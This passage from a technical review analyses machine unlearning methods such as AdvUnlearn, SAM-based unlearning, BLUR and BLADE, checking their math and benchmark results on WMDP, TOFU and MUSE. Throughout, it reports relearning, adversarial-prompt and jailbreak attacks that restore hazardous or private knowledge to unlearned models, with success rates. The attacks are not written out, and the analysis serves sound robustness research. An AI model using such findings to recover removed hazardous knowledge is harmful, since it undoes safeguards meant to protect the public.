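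AdvUnlearn also makes images match their prompts less closely, which FID does not measure. The CLIP score, which measures this match, falls from 0.311 to 0.290 with AdvUnlearn and to 0.302 with ESD.

Styles and objects seem easier to erase than nudity. Attacks on AdvUnlearn succeed 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD. With 50 test prompts per object, 6% is three prompts. A stronger attack in the continuous space of word embeddings still succeeds 39.44% of the time on nudity and 24–48% on the other concepts tested. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger space such an attack can search. But AdvUnlearn also trains on continuous prompts, so I suspect its lower-level search is too weak as well.

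### What AdvUnlearn takes from FAST-BAT

Zhang and colleagues cite the FAST-BAT paper and the bilevel tutorial for the bilevel form, in which attacker and defender have separate losses. They cite FAST-BAT again for the idea of replacing the lower-level problem with a quadratic one that a single step can solve. However, the step they give is FAST-AT's sign step, applied to the prompt instead of an image. It cuts the time per iteration from 78.57 seconds to 12.13, which shortens a training run of 1,000 iterations from about 22 hours to about 3.4.

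The algorithm drops the implicit gradient. After finding the prompt, it treats the prompt as fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. This loses nothing in the one-step version, because the sign step's implicit gradient is zero almost everywhere. That reasoning does not apply to the thirty-step version. In the example above, an attacker who reaches $p = 1$ has minimized the attack loss, but the unlearning loss still has a slope of 4 there, so Danskin's theorem does not imply that the missing term vanishes, even when the attack is perfect. No experiment shows whether including the term would help.

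*Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Di, Yu and colleagues rather than Hong or Sijia Liu, does compute an implicit gradient. Its unlearner leads a Stackelberg game against an auditor, which uses a classifier to try to distinguish forgotten examples from ones the model was never trained on. Liu has also used bilevel optimization to test unlearning. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), which he wrote with Chongyu Fan and two others but not Hong, the upper level searches for the training examples that are hardest to forget, and the lower level unlearns them.

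### From relearning to sharpness-aware minimization

AdvUnlearn's final version leaves the UNet as it was, so it can only protect a model whose users send prompts and cannot edit the weights. For open-weight language models, Fan and colleagues put the change to the weights into the objective. They set the relearning loss to the negative of the forget loss, which makes the two sides exact opposites:

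$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

The radius $\rho$ limits how far the attacker can move the weights. The forget loss has to stay low throughout a small ball around $\theta$, as in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced to help models generalize to new data.

SAM approximates the inner problem with a straight line. Let $g = \nabla \ell_f(\theta)$. For a small $\delta$,

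$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \delta^\top g .$$

The product $\delta^\top g$ is at most $\|\delta\|\,\|g\|$, with equality when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best move within the radius is therefore

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|g\| .$$

So to a first approximation SAM adds a penalty on the length of the gradient.

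The attacker's move depends on $\theta$, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the SAM loss two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\, \ell_f\big(\theta + \delta^*(\theta)\big) = \nabla \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) + \left(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*).$$

SAM drops the second part, which contains the implicit gradient $d\delta^*/d\theta$ and is of order $\rho^2$. The part it keeps is $\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx g + \rho H g/\|g\|$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $\ell_f$. This already contains the derivative of the gradient penalty, $\rho H g/\|g\|$, although Fan and colleagues describe SAM as leaving that derivative out.

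For example, take $\ell_f = \tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$ at $x = 0.01$ and $y = 1$, with $\rho = 0.01$. The ordinary slope in $x$ is 1. SAM uses the slope at the perturbed point, which is 1.71. The full derivative of the SAM loss in $x$ is 1.95, so SAM captures most of the increase without the implicit gradient. As in FAST-BAT, the missing term corrects for linearizing the attack. It would vanish if the attack found an exact and unique worst case on the edge of the ball.

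The linearization also misses curvature when the gradient is zero. Consider two forget losses, $\tfrac{a}{2}\theta^2$ with $a = 100$ and with $a = 1$. An attacker who moves the weights 0.1 from the minimum raises the first loss to 0.5 and the second to only 0.005. Both losses have zero gradient at the minimum, so the penalty $\rho\|g\|$ is zero for both, and the formula for $\delta^*$ divides by zero. Fan and colleagues assume that the gradient is nonzero. They also argue that reaching a stationary point reduces curvature, but the example contradicts this, because the curvature at the first minimum is still 100.

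The blind spot may matter little in practice. Their unlearning runs on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge last only about 125 steps and probably stop well short of a minimum. Near a sharp minimum, SAM also evaluates the slope at some distance from the current weights, where the loss is steep.

### SAM under relearning

Fan and colleagues measure unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test. Guessing on its four-choice questions would score 0.75. *Beyond Sharp Minima* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.45% accuracy for the original Zephyr model, so a score of about 0.36 means that relearning has restored the model's original accuracy. MMLU tests general knowledge. Relearning uses one pass through the samples except in the last column.

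| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO with random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

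SAM slows relearning. After relearning on 20 samples, a model unlearned with SAM loses about a tenth of the unlearning effect, compared with nearly half for plain NPO. But after 60 samples, about three quarters of the effect is gone with SAM.

The other rows weaken the case that the adversary in training is what makes unlearning robust. Averaging weights during training uses no adversary, yet it nearly matches SAM when the attacker has 20 samples. Random perturbations match SAM at 40 samples. SAM's lead is clearest when the attacker makes three passes over the same 20 samples.

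SAM's benefit also depends on the unlearning method. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget texts towards a random vector. It keeps the MMLU score at 0.57, but SAM raises its unlearning effectiveness after relearning on 20 samples only from 0.39 to 0.42. Fan and colleagues attribute this small gain to RMU changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them.

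SAM also helped against adversarial prompts, although its objective doesn't include them. NPO with SAM lost no effectiveness under the prompts tested, while plain NPO lost a lot.

### Relearning beyond the radius

The min-max problem covers only attackers who stay within a distance $\rho$ of the unlearned weights. Fan and colleagues set $\rho = 0.01$, which limits the length of the total change across all seven billion weights. If fine-tuning moved each weight by just one millionth, the total change would be about 0.084, eight times the limit. They do not report how far relearning moved the weights, but a run that restores the knowledge very likely exceeds the limit. Any protection beyond it depends on the loss happening to stay flat further out.

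A larger radius $\rho$ reduces the knowledge the model retains. On a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, raising $\rho$ to 0.1 lowered the word-for-word memory recovered by relearning from 58.38 to 52.96 (the original model scores 99.56), but it also cut retained knowledge from 35.48 to 23.91. At $\rho = 0.001$, recovered memory was 70.9, slightly worse than the 67.52 for NPO without SAM.

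StableUN, the method in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, takes a temporary unlearning step, then averages the forget loss over two perturbed copies of the resulting weights. It chooses the perturbations at random from SAM's step, a scaled gradient step, random noise and an average with earlier weights. A second loss on retained data protects other abilities, and where the two gradients conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the forgetting gradient. Wu and colleagues call this bilevel, but the inner loop is one gradient step on the same weights, which is much closer to MAML than to a problem with a separate attacker.

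Against relearning attacks that use 20 to 80 samples, StableUN improves on the unmodified methods by an average of 14.55% on WMDP-Bio and 10.07% on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the test. Wu and colleagues do not compare StableUN with SAM-based unlearning.

StableUN's default perturbation radius is $10^{-7}$, a hundred thousand times smaller than the one in the SAM experiments. The two radii are not strictly comparable, because StableUN trains small adapters instead of all the weights. Still, a perturbation that small seems better understood as a regularizer than as a simulation of relearning.

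In one ablation, accuracy on the forgotten material rises by only 0.12 points after relearning, compared with 9.91 without StableUN. But the model scores 36.59% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it has little general ability left to protect. (The paper assigns identical figures to WMDP-Bio in one table and WMDP-Cyber in another, so it is unclear which test they come from.)

SAM protects less well against a much longer relearning attack. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, unlearned a whole forget set from Llama-3.1-8B, relearned on 80% of it for up to 100 passes, and tested the model on the other 20%. After unlearning with NPO, relearning brought WMDP-Bio accuracy back to 66.7% without SAM and 61.9% with it, compared with 64.0% for the original model. On WMDP-Cyber the figures were 57.1% and 57.7%, against an original 57.6%. With NPO,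 SAM therefore seems to delay relearning but not prevent it.

Xiao and colleagues explain this without a radius. They split the model's activations on forget texts into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changes the directions with the most variance, and those are also the quickest to recover. In a linearized model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is roughly

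$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. With $cT = 0.05$, a direction with variance 100 recovers by 99%, and one with variance 1 by 5%. Given enough steps the formula predicts full recovery everywhere. To explain why that may not happen, they argue that low-variance directions hold details specific to single examples, which an attacker can't reconstruct from other examples.

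Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before computing the forget loss. It has no inner adversary, so it is neither min-max nor bilevel. They also combine it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters similar directions out of the weight updates. MLP Breaking, one of the base methods below, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The table gives accuracy after relearning, so lower is better.

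| Base method | Bio: alone | Bio: with SAM | Bio: with MCU | Cyber: alone | Cyber: with SAM | Cyber: with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 47.6% | 33.0% | 39.5% | 50.5% | 49.2% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8% | 48.5% | 57.5% | 55.8% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 29.7% | 31.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 28.5% | 31.6% |

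Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM's benefits are limited and inconsistent, and the NPO results support this. Their claim that MCU is more reliable has weaker support. SAM gives lower accuracy than MCU in five of the eight comparisons here, and in six of twelve if we include a third dataset, on the dates of historical events. In one of these cases, RMU with CIR on WMDP-Bio, MMLU also drops from 63.7% to 57.2%. Another may be a copying error, since the row for MLP Breaking with SAM is identical on WMDP-Cyber and the dates dataset. CIR accounts for much of the robustness in the best results, and adding SAM or MCU to it can lower relearned accuracy to within a few points of guessing.

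## Forgetting first, retaining second

SAM-based unlearning puts an attacker into the forget loss but keeps the weight $\lambda$ that trades forgetting against retention. BLUR has no attacker and replaces the trade with a ranking. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *BLUR*, a paper that Hong and Liu co-wrote, state unlearning as

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \ell_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \ell_f(\theta).$$

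BLUR is meant to find the weights that minimize the retain loss among those that minimize the forget loss. Hong's group, the OptimAI Lab (2025), announced this as a "(simple)" bilevel problem, meaning that both levels share one variable. BLUR does not use the implicit gradient because there is no separate lower-level solution to differentiate. The problem also falls outside the tutorial's main class because BLUR requires a lower-level problem with many solutions.

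Taken literally, the main version of BLUR has no lower-level solution at all. It uses the NPO loss,

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer it should forget, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss reaches its lower limit of zero only if $\pi_\theta = 0$, and a language model with finite weights never assigns a probability of exactly zero. In practice BLUR looks for weights at which the forget loss is almost flat.

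### What a weighted sum can already do

Reisizadeh and colleagues motivate the ranking with a one-variable example. The retain loss is $(\theta - 2)^2$ and the forget loss is $|\theta - 1| + |\theta + 1|$, which has its minimum everywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The bilevel answer is therefore $\theta = 1$, the point in that interval closest to 2. They compare it with the weighted sum

$$(\theta - 2)^2 + \lambda\big(|\theta - 1| + |\theta + 1|\big),$$

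where $\lambda$ now multiplies the forget loss. They say that the two problems are not equivalent for an arbitrary $\lambda$, and that as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the solution can be any value in the interval.

The second claim is wrong. For $\theta > 1$, the weighted sum has slope $2(\theta - 2) + 2\lambda$, so its minimum is at $\theta = 2 - \lambda$ when $\lambda < 1$. For every $\lambda \ge 1$, the minimum is at $\theta = 1$, which is exactly the bilevel answer, so there is no need to tune $\lambda$ precisely.

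This works because the forget loss has a kink at 1. If we replace it with the squared distance from $\theta$ to the interval, which has the same minimizers but no kink, the weighted sum has its minimum at

$$\theta = \frac{2 + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

That is 1.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.01 for $\lambda = 99$, and it never reaches 1. Raising $\lambda$ to 99 also makes the sum curve 100 times as sharply as the retain loss alone, so gradient descent needs steps about 100 times smaller to stay stable.

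Language-model losses behave more like the smooth case, so the example shows that a weighted sum with a large weight can put forgetting first, though only approximately and slowly. The paper's measurements on a real model are a better argument against a fixed weight. During NPO unlearning of news articles, the forget and retain gradients mostly pointed in conflicting directions, and the combined step kept switching between favouring one loss and the other. Changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5, 1.5 or 2 did not stop this.

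### The update

BLUR sets the balance afresh at every step. Write $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the forget and retain losses, and look for a direction of the form $u = \xi g_f + g_r$. The requirement is that a small step against $u$ lowers the forget loss at a chosen rate:

$$g_f^\top u = \gamma \|g_f\|^2, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Substituting $u$ and solving for $\xi$ gives $\xi = \gamma - g_f^\top g_r / \|g_f\|^2$, and so

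$$u = \gamma\, g_f + \left( g_r - \frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\|g_f\|^2}\, g_f \right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, u.$$

The bracketed term is the part of the retain gradient orthogonal to the forget gradient, so moving along it leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order.

Suppose $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, $g_f = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (-2, 1)$. The weighted sum of the gradients is $(-1, 1)$. A step of size $\eta$ against this sum raises the forget loss by $\eta$ and lowers the retain loss by $3\eta$. BLUR drops the conflicting part of the retain gradient, $(-2, 0)$, and uses the direction $u = (1, 1)$. The forget loss then falls by $\eta$, but the retain loss rises by $\eta$. This direction equals $3g_f + g_r$, so BLUR in effect raised the weight on forgetting from 1 to 3 for this step.

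The formula removes the part of the retain gradient parallel to the forget gradient, even when that part would help. In the smooth one-variable example, no direction is orthogonal to the forget gradient, so the retain gradient drops out. Starting from $\theta = -3$ with small steps, BLUR converges to $-1$. The retain loss there is 9, compared with 1 at the bilevel solution, although descending the retain loss would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction throughout. A model with billions of weights has many orthogonal directions, so the formula probably wastes much less of the retain gradient there. Removing the parallel part only when the gradients conflict would still avoid this waste.

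### What the theorem guarantees

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, over $T$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|g_f(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2C}{T\eta\gamma} + \frac{L_f\,\eta\,(2+\gamma)^2 C^2}{2\gamma},$$

where $L_f$ limits how fast the forget gradient can change. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A second bound, which adds the squared length of $u$, shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

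The constant $C$ must bound both losses and both gradients at every setting of the weights. The retain loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The assumption can hold only if the weights stay in a region where the losses and gradients are bounded, and the theorem does not prove that they do. The proof also uses exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from small batches.

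Even where the theorem applies, a vanishing forget gradient means only that small changes to the weights barely alter the forget loss. For example, the function $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$ is flat at $\theta = 0$, where its value is 1, although its minimum is 0. The run that ends at $\theta = -1$ in the example above also satisfies the theorem, since both $g_f$ and $u$ go to zero. The NPO gradient is designed to shrink once the answers become improbable on the forget prompts, but other prompts or a little fine-tuning may still elicit those answers.

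### Results on three benchmarks

TOFU is a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, first learns all of them and then has to forget 5% or 10%. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors, so a high value means the test finds little difference. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not need the original model as a reference.

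| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.068 | 0.57 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| BLUR with NPO loss | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

BLUR improves on NPO in every column. SimNPO keeps more utility but forgets less convincingly. The forgetting scores are p-values, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.80 does not mean twice as much forgetting. At the usual threshold of 0.05, NPO also passes both tests.

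The MUSE benchmark tests how well a model forgets news articles and the Harry Potter books. The next table shows the news results for Llama-2-7B. Privacy leakage measures how easily someone could tell that the forgotten articles were in the training data, and 0 is ideal.

| Method | Verbatim memory of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
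| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 109.4 | 37.5 |
| SimNPO | 6.7 | 46.2 | 62.6 | 35.9 |
| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 109.5 | 41.8 |
| BLUR with NPO loss | 0.0 | 29.0 | 109.5 | 46.7 |

BLUR has the best combination of low forget-set knowledge and high retain-set knowledge, but its privacy leakage is as far from zero as the original model's, with the opposite sign. The unlearned model assigns lower probability to the forgotten articles than to articles it has never seen, which can itself reveal what was removed. Its verbatim score is also too low, at 0.0 compared with 20.8 for a model that never trained on the articles. This overshoot hardly matters for hazardous knowledge, but it does matter for privacy requests, which are one of the paper's main reasons for ranking forgetting first.

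On WMDP, BLUR with the RMU losses lowers Zephyr-7B-beta's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 26.9%, close to guessing, and the model scores 57.0% on MMLU. Ordinary RMU gets 31.2% on biology and 57.1% on MMLU. BLUR with the NPO loss reaches 27.6% on biology but only 48.4% on MMLU, so what the model retains depends heavily on the choice of losses.

The hyperparameters complicate the comparison with RMU. RMU weights the retain gradient 1,200 times as heavily as the forget gradient. The appendix to the 2025 version, by Reisizadeh and colleagues, gives $\gamma = 0.00125$ for BLUR with RMU losses, a ratio of 800 before the projection. Some of BLUR's improvement could come from the lower ratio, and the paper does not test RMU at 800.

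The 2025 version has no relearning or jailbreak experiment. The 2026 conference version adds a relearning test, but its main experiments still include no jailbreaks. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO and BLUR models on 600 samples from the news forget set. BLUR's verbatim memory rose from 0.0 to 48.4, 83% of the original model's score, and its forget-set knowledge rose from 29.0 to 50.3. NPO ended higher on both, at 56.6 and 57.6. They conclude that BLUR is more robust, which is fair when comparing final scores. But BLUR's forget-set knowledge rose by 21.3 points and NPO's by 13.7, so BLUR ended lower on that measure because it started lower. The attack also removed BLUR's advantage on the retain set, where both models finished at 41.6.

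### An independent retest

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reran BLUR with the NPO loss, using the original paper's learning rates and $\beta$ values and five random seeds. When the 1B model had to forget 5% of TOFU, utility was 0.518, almost exactly the published 0.52. At 10%, it averaged 0.089, compared with the published 0.55. Since utility can't be negative, no single run could have scored above about 0.45, so none reproduced the published result.

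On the news articles, their BLUR model scored 27.4 on retain-set knowledge instead of 46.7, and 30.2 on forget-set knowledge. Its composite score for forgetting and retention was 0.478, below NPO's 0.522. On the Harry Potter books, BLUR outscored NPO, 0.742 to 0.638. Reisizadeh and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each of their MUSE runs, which may explain part of the gap on news. Their results tables don't show the spread across seeds, so it is hard to tell how unusual the original runs were.

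The retest also covers jailbreaks. Using two simple prompts that press the model to answer, attacks on the BLUR model succeeded 40.0% of the time after it had unlearned 1% of TOFU and 28.2% of the time after it had unlearned 5%, compared with 22.5% and 13.0% for NPO. In both cases BLUR had forgotten less than NPO before the attack, which probably accounts for much of the difference. After BLUR had unlearned 10%, attacks succeeded only 8.7% of the time, but the model had lost most of its general ability.

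### Improving both losses at once

An earlier method from several of the same people treats the two losses as equals. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, with Hong as a co-author, scale both gradients to length one before adding them. In the notation above, their method, normalized gradient difference (NGDiff), uses

$$u = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}.$$

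Neither loss can rise to first order, because the inner product of two unit vectors is never below $-1$. With the gradients from the earlier example, $u$ is about $(0.11, 0.45)$, so the forget loss falls by $0.11\eta$ and the retain loss by $0.24\eta$. In the same situation, BLUR lowers the forget loss by $\eta$ but lets the retain loss rise.

Bu and colleagues also show that the global minimum of any weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither loss can improve without the other getting worse. They add that this guarantees little, since a model that remembers everything perfectly can be Pareto optimal too. BLUR's ranking selects one end of the set of optimal compromises, while NGDiff's final compromise depends on the path that training takes.

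On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, NGDiff cut verbatim memory to 0.002 and kept utility at 0.724, compared with 0.011 and 0.324 for an equally weighted difference of losses. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that BLUR beats NGDiff on news and hazardous biology. NGDiff with RMU losses scores 35.6% on hazardous biology, but its MMLU score of 57.4% is slightly higher than BLUR's. For the MUSE tests, however, they ran NGDiff at a constant learning rate. The original method adjusts the rate automatically, which raised utility from 0.61 to 0.75 in a test on a smaller model. The published gap on news may therefore overstate BLUR's advantage.

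### For and against the ranking

The case for ranking forgetting above retaining rests on uses where incomplete removal is a failure. If the law requires an operator to delete someone's data, a more capable model does not make up for leaving some of it in. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *OFMU*, make the same argument for harmful content and use the same order of levels. Their method first takes a few steps that raise the ordinary training loss on the forget set while penalizing similarity between the forget and retain gradients. It then takes one step that restores performance on the retain set.

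To link the levels, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri penalize the squared gradient of the forgetting objective. But that gradient is also close to zero in a model that has memorized the forget set well, so the penalty cannot distinguish forgetting from remembering, and only the preceding ascent steps do. The convergence proof for those steps also has a problem. It assumes that the objective is convex, but gradient ascent on a convex function such as $\theta^2$ diverges. The inequality in the proof holds for concave functions.

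OFMU's results on TOFU favor utility more than BLUR's. On the same 1B model, after forgetting 10% of the data, OFMU scores 0.43 for forget quality and 0.60 for utility. Its WMDP results are harder to use because the paper treats higher accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity as better, the reverse of the benchmark's purpose. OFMU's 73.0% on biology is the highest score among the unlearning methods in its table, so it is the least effective of them at removing hazardous knowledge.

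A strict ranking has a drawback even when the optimization works. Suppose one model has a forget loss of 0 and a retain loss of 10, and another has 0.001 and 0.5. The bilevel problem selects the first, although most people would want the second. The forget loss is also only a proxy for what the model knows, so giving it absolute priority can sacrifice real abilities for meaningless differences in that loss. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that the reverse order works less well both conceptually and numerically, but they give no figures for it.

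BLADE uses the reverse order. Each round takes three steps to repair performance on the retain set, then one forgetting step under a constraint that keeps the retain loss within a budget. The weight on that constraint rises quickly after a violation, then falls slowly. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that forgetting is destructive, so an inner loop that only forgets would do damage faster than the outer loop could repair it. That objection applies more to OFMU than to BLUR, which has no inner loop and combines the forget and retain gradients in every step.

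When they swapped the levels in a test on the Harry Potter books, BLADE's composite score fell from 0.823 to 0.506. Retain-set knowledge hardly changed, at 65.1 points compared with 65.8, but the swapped version failed to forget. Its verbatim memory score was 64.3 instead of 0 because the weight on the retain constraint grew out of control. Removing the inner loop gave a composite score of 0.819, so the nesting itself contributes almost nothing on this benchmark. Removing the constraint instead lowered the score to 0.233.

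The forget loss matters as much as the constraint. BLADE's loss pushes the model towards uncertainty about each forgotten word until it reaches 70% of the maximum, where the gradient becomes zero. Replacing this loss with the NPO loss dropped the score to 0.009. A loss like BLADE's would also suit BLUR's formulation, because every sufficiently uncertain model would minimize it, and the retain loss could then be minimized over all those models. BLUR's update formula divides by zero when the forget gradient is zero, so it would need a separate rule for that case. The natural choice would be to follow the retain gradient.

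BLADE resists jailbreak prompts well, with success rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and 2.6% on the three TOFU splits. But fine-tuning it for one pass over the forget set lowered its composite score by an average of 69%, compared with 61% for PDU, a rival method that also constrains the retain loss. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did not include BLUR in that test. They think the optimizer moves the weights just far enough to remove the answers, and they suggest adding an adversarial objective to the forgetting step.
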